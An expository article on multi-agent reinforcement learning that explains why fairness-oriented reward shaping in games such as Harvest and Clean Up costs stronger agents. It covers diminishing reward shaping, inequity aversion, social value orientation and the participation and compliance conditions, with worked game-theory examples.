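# Why stronger agents decline reward shaping that helps the group, and what could make them accept it

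## Rewards, returns and rules among learning agents

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in one environment, each trying to increase its own numerical reward. When they share a resource, the faster or better-equipped agents can take most of it. Designers can change the rewards used in training so that the strong agents leave more for the rest. This often makes the strong agents worse off, and if each agent has a different owner, the owners of the strong ones have to agree to the change.

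Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that a rule that keeps weaker agents from starving lowers what the stronger agents collect, so there is "no incentive for the stronger agents" to adopt it. Once the others have adopted it, a stronger agent gains even more by breaking it, because the others are holding back. In the paper's simulation, five agents gathered apples on a grid, and a stronger agent needed one time step to gather five apples where a weaker agent needed two. A strong agent collected 887.2 apples per episode when all five followed the rule, and 1,110.0, about a quarter more, when it alone ignored the rule. Sun and colleagues give no figure for a run in which nobody follows the rule, so the experiment does not show how much the strong agent lost when the rule was introduced.

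### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learning agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is just a number: +1 for an apple, say. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions. For each thing the agent might observe, the policy gives a probability to each action open to it, and training adjusts those probabilities so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. An episode is one run of the environment from start to finish. The agent's return is the total reward it actually collects over that run. For agent i in an episode of T steps,

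Rᵢ = rᵢ(1) + rᵢ(2) + … + rᵢ(T).

Learning algorithms usually maximise a slightly different total, in which later rewards count for less. They multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ normally lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an apple now counts as 1 and an apple ten steps from now as about 0.35. The choice of γ matters a good deal when the benefits of restraint come only later.

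With several agents, the environment becomes a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. What happens next and the reward each agent receives depend on the actions of all the agents. The usual shortcut is for each agent to learn as if the others were part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this is exact only while the others' policies stay fixed, and during training they all change at once.

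The results can be bad for everybody. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built a game in which apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and never grow back in a patch the agents have stripped bare. A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, but a group of independent learners became so quick at harvesting that they emptied the map partway through each episode. At the low point they collected fewer than half as many apples as at the start of training, when they were moving at random.

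### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory represents this kind of conflict in a small table. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the version by Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), a player who defects gains 1, and a player who cooperates gives the other player 3. The first number in each cell is the payoff for the player choosing the row.

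| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is the action that earns a player the most, given what the others do. Defecting earns 4 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. Defecting is therefore a dominant action, meaning that it is a best reply whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best reply to the rest, so no player can earn more by changing only their own action. The only Nash equilibrium here is mutual defection, which earns each player 1, although each would earn 3 if both cooperated.

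An equilibrium need not involve dominant actions. Sun and colleagues describe two self-driving cars that meet head-on and must each swerve left or right. Each earns 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. Neither action is dominant, but both cars swerving left is an equilibrium, and so is both swerving right. A rule to swerve left is enough to coordinate them, since a car that expects the other to follow it does best by following it too. The rule is therefore self-enforcing and needs no outside authority, unlike a rule to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

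The same vocabulary carries over to learning agents if each "action" stands for a whole policy. Sun and colleagues sort policies into compliant ones (C), which follow all the rules in force, and defecting ones (D), which break at least one. Write fᵢ(C, others) for what agent i earns by complying, given what the others do. The problem exists when, for at least one agent,

fᵢ(C, others) < fᵢ(D, others),

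and a solution has to bring about

fᵢ(C, others) ≥ fᵢ(D, others) for every agent i.

In both lines, "others" means a population that mostly complies already (at least 80% in the experiments). If the second line holds, everyone complying is a Nash equilibrium.

A rule that protects weak agents can be harder to sustain than cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because a strong agent that does well when nobody holds back may have no reason to agree to it. Willis and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma only if every player earns more when all cooperate than when all defect. The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, so both prisoners would sign a binding agreement to cooperate.

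### Two kinds of reward shaping

Reward shaping means changing the reward an agent is trained on to change how it behaves. The agent learns from this shaped reward, which Sun and colleagues call "mental reward", but its return is still counted in the original reward, in apples or money.

Much of the early work on shaping aimed only to speed up learning where the real reward comes late, but the added rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a well-known case from 1998 in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus on every lap.

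The paper behind those slides, Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), gives the repair. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, for instance a higher one the nearer the cyclist is to the goal. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent now gains reward for approaching the goal and loses reward for retreating from it. When the discounted bonuses are summed over an episode, the potential at each intermediate step is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting state's potential remains, provided the final state has potential zero. Since the agent cannot choose where it starts, the shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount, and the policy that was best before is still best. No other kind of added reward guarantees this in all environments.

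Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the matching result for many agents. Potential-based shaping leaves every Nash equilibrium of the game in place and adds none, whereas for any other form of shaping there may be games whose equilibria change. According to *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it also makes no difference to the equilibria how many of the agents use it. An owner who adopts potential-based shaping therefore gives up nothing at a given equilibrium, and there is little to quarrel over. (A game may have several equilibria, and which of them the agents learn is a separate matter.)

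For the same reason, this kind of shaping is of little use to a designer who dislikes all the available equilibria. To make strong agents leave more for weak ones, the designer needs a shaped reward that changes which policy is best. Diminishing reward shaping, the rule in the apple simulation, reduces an agent's reward in training for further apples when it has just collected several. Other methods add a term that depends on how the other agents are doing. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, test several such terms, including one that penalises an agent in training for being either behind or ahead of the others.

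These methods do change behaviour, but Willis and colleagues object that a reward that includes more than the game's own payoff "may not be rational to adopt" for self-interested, independent agents. This objection holds in some games but not others. In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026) let each household accept or refuse shaping for the agent that schedules its appliances. In their simplest example, two households both run an appliance at the hour they prefer, which drives up the price, and each pays $500. If one moved to another time, its cost would rise to $550, including the inconvenience, and the other's would fall to $250. The total would fall from $1,000 to $800, but neither household has a reason to be the one that moves.

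Taking turns solves this, and Perera and colleagues shape the reward so that agents settle on it more readily. When only one side adopts the shaping, the other side gains more, at least where the agents discount the future heavily. The adopter still does better than if nobody had adopted, so adopting alone can be worthwhile even when others free-ride. But the two sides in this model are identical and each can expect its turn at the good hour, whereas a strong agent asked to leave apples for a weak one can expect no such turn.

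### Measures of group welfare

Nothing so far settles what it means for a rule to be good for the group. Perolat and colleagues hold that no single number can adequately track a group whose members' interests partly conflict, and they use several. Two of them concern returns. One is the sum of all returns (which they divide by the length of the episode). The other is equality, one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

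E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ),

where N is the number of agents. E equals 1 when all returns are the same and falls as they spread apart. A third common measure is the return of the worst-off agent, which Willis and colleagues trace to the philosopher John Rawls.

These measures can disagree. Suppose a fast, a middling and a slow agent gather apples under three possible arrangements, with the following invented returns.

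| Arrangement | Returns | Sum | Equality | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 16, 6, 2 | **24** | 0.61 | 2 |
| Mild rule | 9, 6, 5 | 20 | 0.87 | **5** |
| Strict rule | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | **1.00** | 4 |

Each arrangement is best on one measure. The mild rule lowers the total by four apples, so anyone who calls it socially beneficial must be relying on equality or on how much the worst-off agent gets. The strict rule is perfectly equal but leaves even the slow agent with less than the mild rule would. The fast agent loses under both rules, whichever measure the designer chose.

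Willis and colleagues say that even the prisoner's dilemma does not meet their definition of a social dilemma if welfare means the return of the worst-off player. This is because a player who switches to cooperation while the other keeps defecting raises the sum of the payoffs from 2 to 4 but lowers the worst-off player's payoff from 1 to 0.

Mohamed and colleagues found that the group of trained agents with the highest total return had much lower Nash welfare than a more equal group. Nash welfare is a form of geometric mean that equals the average return when all agents earn the same and drops towards zero when any agent earns nothing. In their version of the game Clean Up, five agents eat apples that stop growing when waste fills a river, and cleaning the river earns the cleaner nothing. The most productive group trained on a reward that credited each agent with the others' gains. It collected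 1,530 apples, but its two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. A group trained to dislike unequal outcomes collected about 12% fewer apples and split both the apples and the cleaning almost evenly. Nash welfare was 70 for the first group and 270 for the second.

Such conflicts do not always arise. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI models built from two-player games, the same outcomes are best in 90% of scenarios whether they are judged by the sum of payoffs, the worst-off player's payoff or a version of Nash welfare. The exceptions are all games of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way. Disagreement seems more likely with rules that move resources from strong agents to weak ones, since these rules deliberately lower the highest return.

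### Who enforces the rule

If one company trains all the agents, it can give every one of them the shaped reward and the problem disappears. An outside authority that can punish violations has a similar effect. Willis and colleagues mention legal contracts, under which the injured party can go to court. In electricity markets the authority is often the utility company, which steers consumers through prices. Perera and colleagues object that such schemes need all consumers to take part and that consumers can exploit them by reporting false information.

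When agents have separate owners and no authority above them, they must enforce rules themselves. People often keep rules that leave them worse off, which Sun and colleagues attribute to fear of the authorities or to civic education. They see no reason to expect either from an agent whose training rewards only its own gains. Willis and colleagues say social norms last because group members find it beneficial to follow them or have come to hold them as their own, and because others may penalise whoever breaks them. Sun and colleagues propose similar enforcement, in which compliant agents boycott defectors, acting to lower a defector's return even at some loss to themselves. This requires a compliant majority. If too few agents accept the rule at the start, Sun and colleagues expect the boycott to fail and every agent to end up defecting.

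## How fairness-oriented reward shaping works and whom it costs

The rule in the 2019 apple simulation came from a 2018 paper by the same four researchers, *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping* (Sun, Chang and colleagues). It is based on diminishing marginal utility, the economic idea that each further unit of a good is worth less to someone who already has plenty. If a fast agent is trained with rewards that shrink over a long run of apples, it has less reason to take them all, and slower agents may get some.

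Two other methods, inequity aversion and social value orientation, make each agent's training depend on how its rewards compare with everyone else's. Diminishing reward shaping mostly penalises agents that collect quickly, whereas these methods can penalise agents for being behind as well as for being ahead. An agent that starts at a disadvantage may therefore close the gap in ways the designer did not want.

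### Diminishing reward shaping

At each time step t the agent adds up the reward it has received over the last W steps, where W is the length of the window:

I(t) = r(t−1) + r(t−2) + … + r(t−W).

It then learns from its actual reward multiplied by a factor F that depends on this recent total:

r′(t) = r(t) × F(I(t)).

The agent also observes the recent total. Without it, the same apple in the same place would sometimes bring a larger reward and sometimes a smaller one, and the agent could not tell why. The agent needs no information about anyone else's rewards, which Sun and colleagues consider an advantage over having every agent learn from the group's total.

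They try three forms of shaping, each with a setting τ (tau) that governs when the discount starts to bite:

- The exponential form multiplies the reward by e^(−I/τ), so each apple in the window makes the next one worth less.
- The step form leaves the reward alone while I is at most τ, and cuts it to 0 above that.
- The negative step form also leaves the reward alone up to τ, but above τ it counts the reward as −1.

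The 2019 simulation used the negative step form with a window of 3 and a threshold of 2. Suppose a fast agent can take one apple every step.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples in the previous three steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| What an apple counts for in training | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The fourth apple in a row counts as −1, and so does every later one for as long as the agent keeps going. If it skips a step, the recent total falls back to 2 and the next apple counts as +1 again. The agent therefore does best to take three apples and then pause, which over twelve steps gives it 9 apples instead of 12. (This treats an empty step as worth 0. Read literally, the printed formula charges −1 for an empty step above the threshold too. The agent would then do better to pause after every second apple, and would end up with 8.)

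A slow agent that gets an apple every second step never has more than two in its window, so it stays within the threshold without changing its behavior. The rule applies to both agents but restrains only the fast one. The exponential form also discounts the slow agent's apples. With the same window and τ = 2, each one counts as e^(−1/2), or about 0.61, because the window always contains one earlier apple.

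Restraining the fast agent does not necessarily help the slow one. In Sun and colleagues' 2019 simulation, weak agents averaged 796.2 apples when every agent complied. When one strong agent ignored the rule, the four compliant agents still averaged 795.5. If those four were all weak, as the set-up suggests, the strong agent gave up more than 200 apples by complying, while the weak agents gained less than one each on average. Perhaps the weak agents, like the slow agent in the example, were limited by their speed rather than by the supply of apples.

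### Gathering and Hunter Prey

The 2018 experiments used two small games in which agents differed only in how fast they moved. In the two-player versions, the strong agent made two moves per time step and the weak agent made one. With three players, the fastest made three moves and the slowest made one. Every agent started in a corner and learned independently. Agents could see the whole map but not each other's accumulated rewards. Each episode lasted 1,000 time steps.

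Gathering took place on a 5 × 5 grid. Apples appeared only in some of the central cells, so that the agents would get in each other's way, and by default grew back after five time steps. The shaping window was also five steps. In Hunter Prey, the agents chased one prey at a time, and when an agent caught it, another appeared somewhere on the map. The shaping window was ten steps. To speed up learning, Sun and colleagues also gave the hunters a potential-based bonus for getting closer to the prey, and multiplied the sum of reward and bonus by F.

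They measured equality by entropy. If Rᵢ is agent i's return and R is the sum of all returns, then

H = −Σᵢ (Rᵢ/R) log₂(Rᵢ/R).

For two agents, H is 1 when they collect the same amount and 0 when one of them collects everything. Returns of 10 and 4 give an H of about 0.86. Agents can share equally and still collect little, so Sun and colleagues also looked at the total.

In both games the weaker agent collected noticeably more with shaping than without it, and entropy rose. Results were similar in three-player Gathering. Sun and colleagues recommend the step form because it worked over a wider range of τ. They also report that raising τ generally made the stronger agent less greedy, except with the exponential form. This is odd, since a higher threshold should let an agent take more before the discount begins.

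They remark that the total tends to be lower with the shaping. In these games, a new apple or prey appears only after an agent has taken the old one. If the strong agent passes up an apple and the weak agent is slow to reach it, the next apple appears later, so some of what the strong agent gives up goes to nobody.

The shaping worked much less well when apples were scarce. In a further test on Gathering, with the step form and τ = 6, it reduced the strong agent's dominance when apples reappeared at a rate of 1/5 but had little effect at a rate of 1/20. When apples are rare, even a fast agent seldom collects enough within the window to pass the threshold. Sun and colleagues intended a strong agent to hold back only once it is "satisfied", and still to end up with more than a weak one. This is awkward for a rule meant to keep weak agents from starving, because it gives them little protection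 when apples are scarce.

### Inequity aversion

Inequity aversion comes from experiments on people, who free-ride on joint projects but keep cooperating if they can punish free riders, even when punishing costs them something. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, showed in 1999 that this and other puzzles disappear if some people care about equity. In their model, agent i's payoff rᵢ becomes

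uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where N is the number of agents and the sums run over all the others. The weight α sets the penalty for being behind, and β the penalty for being ahead. Researchers often refer to these as envy and guilt.

Take two harvesters that share one field, a strong one with a return of 10 and a weak one with a return of 4. Let the weight for being ahead be 0.25 and the weight for being behind 0.5. The gap is 6, so the shaped rewards are

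strong: 10 − 0.25 × 6 = 8.5
weak: 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1.

The shaping reduces the weak harvester's reward more than the strong one's, although neither has lost any apples yet. Whether either does depends on how the two behave once they learn from the shaped rewards.

If the strong harvester handed over one apple, the returns would be 9 and 5, and its shaped reward would fall from 8.5 to 8, so it would still prefer to keep the apple. Giving one up raises its shaped reward only if the weak harvester gains more than three apples, which can happen when harvesting less lets a resource regrow, but not in a plain transfer. With β above 0.5, the strong harvester would hand over apples one for one until the two were level.

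The weak harvester now has a motive to destroy the strong harvester's apples. Destroying one shrinks the gap by 1 and raises the weak harvester's shaped reward by 0.5. It would be willing to lose up to a third of an apple of its own to do this, which would leave both harvesters with fewer apples.

Applying the model to learning agents takes one further step, because rewards arrive at different moments. An agent that has just eaten an apple would look richer than a neighbour that is about to eat one. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, therefore compared running totals that fade with time:

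eᵢ(t) = γλ × eᵢ(t−1) + rᵢ(t),

where γ is the discount factor and λ sets how fast old rewards fade. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, for instance, an apple counts for half as much after about six steps. Each agent has to be able to see everyone's running total.

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in the river-cleaning game Clean Up and in Harvest, a variant of Perolat and colleagues' apple game. In both games, an agent could fine another, which reduced its own reward by 1 and its target's by 50. Ordinary self-interested learners did badly in both games.

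Guilt worked well in Clean Up. An agent that was ahead could reduce its penalty by cleaning, since this produced apples for the others, and the groups settled on two of the five agents doing most of the cleaning. This needed a group made up of guilty agents, and Hughes and colleagues admit that such agents are "quite exploitable". This is partly because the penalty for being ahead grows with the number of agents left behind, so a defector's penalty is largest when nearly everyone else is cooperating and very small when few are.

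Envy worked better in Harvest. A single envious agent among the five stopped overharvesting by fining the agents that pulled ahead, but the fines used up a huge amount of the group's reward. In Clean Up, envy did not help, because fining a free rider doesn't directly make cleaning more attractive.

Fairness-oriented shaping may also make the split more equal without giving the group much more to share. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents on a harder version of Clean Up in which half of all cleaning attempts failed. Inequity-averse pairs had an equality score of 0.60, against 0.34 for selfish pairs, but collected hardly more apples per time step (0.14 against 0.12). Wei and colleagues explain that the free rider mostly left the other agent a share of the apples, while the pair cleaned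 no more than before. Their own method, which adds altruism to inequity aversion, reached 0.31 apples per time step. However, it used agents that gave the other's return more than twice the weight of their own, which is a large demand to make of an agent with a separate owner.

### Social value orientation

Psychologists use social value orientation to describe how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. According to *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), some people want the most for themselves, some want the largest lead over others, prosocial people want the most for everyone together, and altruists want the most for others.

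McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express the preference as an angle. If r̄ is the average reward of the other agents, agent i's reward angle is

θᵢ = arctan(r̄ / rᵢ).

The angle is 0° if agent i gets everything, 45° if it gets the same as the others' average, and 90° if it gets nothing and they get something. The designer gives each agent a target angle θ* and a weight w, and the agent learns from

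uᵢ = rᵢ − w × |θ* − θᵢ|.

With returns of 10 and 4, the strong harvester's angle is about 22° and the weak one's is about 68°. If both have a target of 45°, each is about 23° away. A weight of 0.1 per degree then subtracts 2.3 from each return, leaving shaped rewards of 7.7 and 1.7. Unlike inequity aversion, this formula has no separate weights for being ahead and behind. The penalty depends only on the ratio of the rewards, so it would be the same for returns of 100 and 40.

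McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 equally capable agents and drew five for each episode. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. They used Clean Up and a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. Fines count as negative reward, so total reward can fall below zero.

| Target angle | Harvest: total | Harvest: equality | Clean Up: total | Clean Up: equality |
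|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° for all (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| 45° for all (equal shares) | 666 | **0.97** | 1 | 0.54 |
| 90° for all (altruistic) | **1,553** | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | **1,939** | **0.87** |

Agents that aimed for equal shares got them in Harvest but collected little more than selfish agents, and in Clean Up they collected almost nothing. The altruistic populations collected far more in total, but a few agents received most of it. Even when every agent wants the reward to go to others, some agents have to eat the apples, so a minority specialised in collecting while most served the group.

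The mixed populations largely avoided this, and they show most clearly which agents lose out. McKee and colleagues examined the individual agents in one mixed population from each game. In Clean Up, agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river. In both games, the higher an agent's target, the more the rewards in its groups favoured the other agents. The agents did not differ in ability, so the disadvantage fell on those the designers had given high targets, whichever agents they were. A designer who wanted stronger agents to take on this disadvantage would have to give them the high targets.

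### When the agents are unequal

Both comparison methods treat a difference in rewards as a sign that an agent is behaving badly. This is reasonable if the agents are identical, but Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) show in *Fairness over Equality* that it can go wrong when the agents differ.

Their simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma in which the second prisoner has a prior conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers, with the first prisoner's payoff listed first.

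| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

When both prisoners cooperate, the second is five years worse off than the first. If the second defects while the first still cooperates, the second gains one year and the gap shrinks to two. Inequity aversion also rewards the smaller gap. With a weight of 0.5 for being behind, the second prisoner's shaped payoff rises from −8.5 to −6, so defecting gains 2.5 instead of 1. Shaping meant to encourage cooperation has made defection more tempting for the disadvantaged player.

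Demir and colleagues then built unequal versions of two learning games. In Coins, a red and a blue agent can pick up coins of either colour. When one takes the other's coin, it gains one point and the other agent loses two. In the unequal version, one agent earned 1.5 per coin and the other 0.5. The penalties changed in proportion, so the high-reward agent lost 3 when the other took its coin and the low-reward agent lost 1. In Harvest, five of the ten agents earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5. Agents could also zap each other, removing the target from the game for 25 steps.

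Without a social term in their rewards, the two agents in Coins picked up coins of both colours, and their average return fell to around zero. Inequity aversion produced some cooperation but worked less well for the high-reward agent. Social value orientation with a target of 45° barely helped.

The failures were worse in Harvest. Inequity aversion hurt the low-reward agents, which it should have helped. They fell behind and took such heavy penalties that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Under social value orientation, both types zapped equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that low-reward agents were targeting them, since removing a high-reward agent narrows the gap. Low-reward agents were the more aggressive type even without shaping, so the method was not the only cause of the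 hostility.

When agents had unequal abilities, inequity aversion raised returns but also widened the gap between stronger and weaker agents. The test was a version of Harvest in which five agents had a wider zapping range but all agents received the same reward per apple.

Demir and colleagues propose three repairs. The first is to judge each agent against its own record. Before the comparison, they rescale an agent's fading total e using the lowest and highest values that it has reached so far:

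ê = (e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min).

An agent at the bottom of its range scores 0 and one at the top scores 1. In the prison example, mutual cooperation puts both prisoners at 0.67, so there is no gap to penalize. If the second prisoner defects while the first cooperates, the second scores 1 and the first scores 0, and the shaping penalizes the defector for being ahead.

This repair lets the stronger harvester keep its lead, as long as it doesn't do better relative to its own range than the weaker one does. Suppose the stronger harvester's total can range from 0 to 20 and the weaker one's from 0 to 8. Returns of 10 and 4 then put each at half of its maximum, so neither receives a penalty.

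The second repair works in the opposite direction by giving each agent its own multiplier φ on the social part of its reward, so that agents with more influence on the environment have a stronger reason to hold back. Demir and colleagues compare this to progressive taxation. For the inequity-averse agents in Harvest, they set φ to 6 for high-reward agents and 4 for low-reward ones. In Coins, the values were 12 and 4. The multiplier applies to both inequity-aversion weights, so it increases a strong agent's penalty for being behind as well as for being ahead.

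The designer decides what counts as having more influence. In another version of Coins, one agent had an unusual power: when it took the other's coin, only coins of its own colour appeared for the next 25 steps. Demir and colleagues gave this agent a multiplier of 8 and the ordinary agent 13.5. The power handicapped an agent that used it selfishly, because the ordinary agent then collected most of those coins. Demir and colleagues chose the multipliers themselves in these experiments, but suggest that agents might learn them in future.

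The third repair removes the need for every agent to see everyone's rewards. Each agent reads the scores of the agents it can see and, for the rest, uses the most recent estimate held by one of those visible agents. This suits a designer who controls all the agents. If the agents had separate owners, a strong agent could reduce its penalty by getting others to report inflated scores, or could report a false score of its own to change how they behave.

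With all three changes, both agents in Coins learned to collect only their own colour, and they learned this faster than with the original methods. In Harvest, the low-reward agents no longer stood still or singled out the high-reward ones, and both types harvested more sustainably. Demir and colleagues made all three changes together, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the heavier weight on the stronger agents.

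### Imposed by the designer

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose each agent's reward. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2018 that every agent, strong or weak, should have the diminishing reward. McKee and colleagues drew target angles from a distribution, and Demir and colleagues assigned a multiplier to each type. None of them let an agent, or an owner acting for it, compare its return with and without the shaping and then choose. The experiments therefore show how agents behave once they have the shaped reward, but give little reason to expect a self-interested agent to adopt it.

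Better learning algorithms don't fill this gap. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) object in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* that many fairness methods, including some based on reward shaping, lack rigorous guarantees. Their method is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, and it has a setting that shifts the group's objective from the highest total return towards a fairer distribution. But the agents still learn from an objective for the whole group, which an owner who cares only about one agent's return may not want.

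A few results suggest that such an owner would be right to hesitate. Guilty agents were easy to exploit, and agents with high target angles ended up in groups where the others did relatively well. McKee and colleagues also quote an older finding from social psychology that, in a number of games, once one player has adopted a prosocial preference, the other does better by pursuing only its own payoffs than by adopting one too. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether inequity aversion would emerge if the agents' rewards evolved instead of coming from a designer.

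## Why the stronger agent declines

An owner deciding whether to adopt a shaped reward is playing a game against the other owners. Each owner either adopts the shaping or leaves it out, the agents train, and each owner's payoff is the return its agent collects, not counting the shaping. The shaping is excluded because an agent trained to dislike being ahead may score better on its shaped reward after giving up apples, even though its owner then has fewer apples.

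Two comparisons matter to the owner of agent i. The participation condition compares a world with the rule to a world without it:

fᵢ(everyone complies) ≥ fᵢ(nobody complies).

The compliance condition, which the first section gave as the test of a solution, takes the others' compliance as given:

fᵢ(i complies, the others comply) ≥ fᵢ(i defects, the others comply).

If only the compliance condition fails, the agent is a free rider, because it gains from the rule but would gain more if it alone were exempt. If the participation condition fails, the agent is worse off with the rule than without it.

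The conditions matter at different times. Suppose a rule takes effect only if every owner signs. The owner of a free rider signs and then cheats, while the owner of a net loser refuses to sign. Punishment helps only with the cheating. The boycott Sun and colleagues propose makes defection less profitable, but it doesn't change either side of the participation condition, because there is nobody to boycott when everyone complies and nobody to carry out a boycott when no one does. A net loser might therefore follow a rule for fear of a boycott and still vote against it whenever it can.

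### Two harvesters and one resource

The two harvesters in the previous section had fixed returns. To see whether they would accept a rule, they need a resource to compete for. Let the strong harvester put in effort x and the weak one effort y. Each unit of effort yields 12 minus the total effort, so each harvester's work reduces what the other gets. The strong harvester is stronger in that its effort costs nothing, whereas the weak one pays 3 per unit. Their returns are

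strong: x(12 − x − y)
weak: y(12 − x − y) − 3y = y(9 − x − y).

Without a rule, each chooses the effort that maximises its own return given the other's. Setting each derivative to zero gives the best replies

x = (12 − y)/2 and y = (9 − x)/2,

and both hold only at x = 5 and y = 2. Total effort is then 7 and each unit yields 5. The strong harvester earns 5 × 5 = 25, and the weak one earns 2 × (5 − 3) = 4.

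Suppose a designer caps each harvester's effort at 3 units, much as the step form of diminishing reward shaping trains an agent to stop at a threshold. The weak harvester's best reply to an effort of 3 is also 3, so it raises its effort and offsets part of the strong harvester's reduction. The table compares the cap with two other arrangements, using the equality measure from the first section.

| Arrangement | Efforts (strong, weak) | Strong | Weak | Sum | Equality |
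|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5, 2 | 25 | 4 | 29 | 0.64 |
| Cap of 3 each | 3, 3 | 18 | **9** | 27 | **0.83** |
| Each cuts half a unit | 4.5, 1.5 | 27 | 4.5 | 31.5 | 0.64 |
| Strong harvester alone | 6, 0 | **36** | 0 | **36** | 0.50 |

The cap more than doubles the weak harvester's return, raising it by 5, but lowers the strong harvester's return by 7. Their combined return falls by 2 even though the total harvest rises from 35 to 36, because the weak harvester now does half the work and only its return is reduced by effort. Anyone who recommends this cap therefore has to do so for the sake of equality or the worst-off.

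Both conditions fail for the strong harvester. It earns 18 under the rule but would earn 25 without it. And if the weak harvester keeps its effort at 3, the strong one can earn 20.25 by raising its own effort to 4.5.

Any uniform cap that restrains the strong harvester, even a looser one, leaves it worse off than having no rule. As the cap tightens from 5 to 3, the weak harvester adds half a unit of effort for every unit the strong one gives up, and the strong one's return keeps falling (it is 22 at a cap of 4). Below 3, the cap binds both harvesters, and the strong one earns less than 18.

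If each harvester instead cuts its effort by half a unit, both do better, so the participation condition holds for both. The compliance condition still fails because each can gain by free riding. With the weak harvester's effort at 1.5, the strong one does best at 5.25, earning 27.56 instead of 27. With the strong harvester's effort at 4.5, the weak one does best at 2.25, earning 5.06 instead of 4.5. Relative to its return, the weak harvester gains more by free riding, about 12% against 2% for the strong one.

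This agreement is a prisoner's dilemma, which a binding contract would solve. But it does very little for the weak harvester, which has to cut its effort by a quarter while the strong one cuts by a tenth, and equality hardly changes. No other division of effort lets the weak harvester earn more than about 5.8 without pushing the strong one below 25, whereas the cap would have given the weak harvester 9. Without some payment, the strong harvester wouldn't agree to most of what the designer wanted.

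### What the definition of a social dilemma leaves out

Much of the research on cooperation among learning agents excludes the net loser by definition. Willis and colleagues require every player to prefer universal cooperation to universal defection, because they want the gains from cooperation spread widely. They also require that each player's switch to cooperation raise group welfare, whatever the others do. The cap of 3 fails both requirements when welfare is measured by the sum.

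Work on unequal agents keeps the first of these requirements. Demir and colleagues define an asymmetric dilemma as one in which agents receive different payoffs in the same situation, but every agent must still do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection. In their example, the prisoner with a prior conviction serves six years under mutual cooperation and seven under mutual defection. Good results in such games show that a method can deal with free riders of unequal strength, but the games include no agent that mutual cooperation leaves worse off than mutual defection.

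Economists who design schemes for separate parties usually include the participation condition explicitly. *Collective Upkeep* (2024) studies agents who share a machine that somebody has to repair. If the agents are identical, the scheme with the highest total welfare leaves none of them worse off than if they had stayed out. If their preferences differ, that scheme may leave some of them worse off, and a designer who needs everyone's consent can ask each agent to contribute only up to a limit.

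A similar problem appears in machine learning when agents can hand their decisions to a mediator, a program that acts for those who commit to it. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that self-interested agents may not want to commit to a mediator trained only to maximise total welfare. The paper therefore adds two constraints to the mediator's training. One makes committing worthwhile for an agent, and the other stops an agent that doesn't commit from earning more than it would have by committing.

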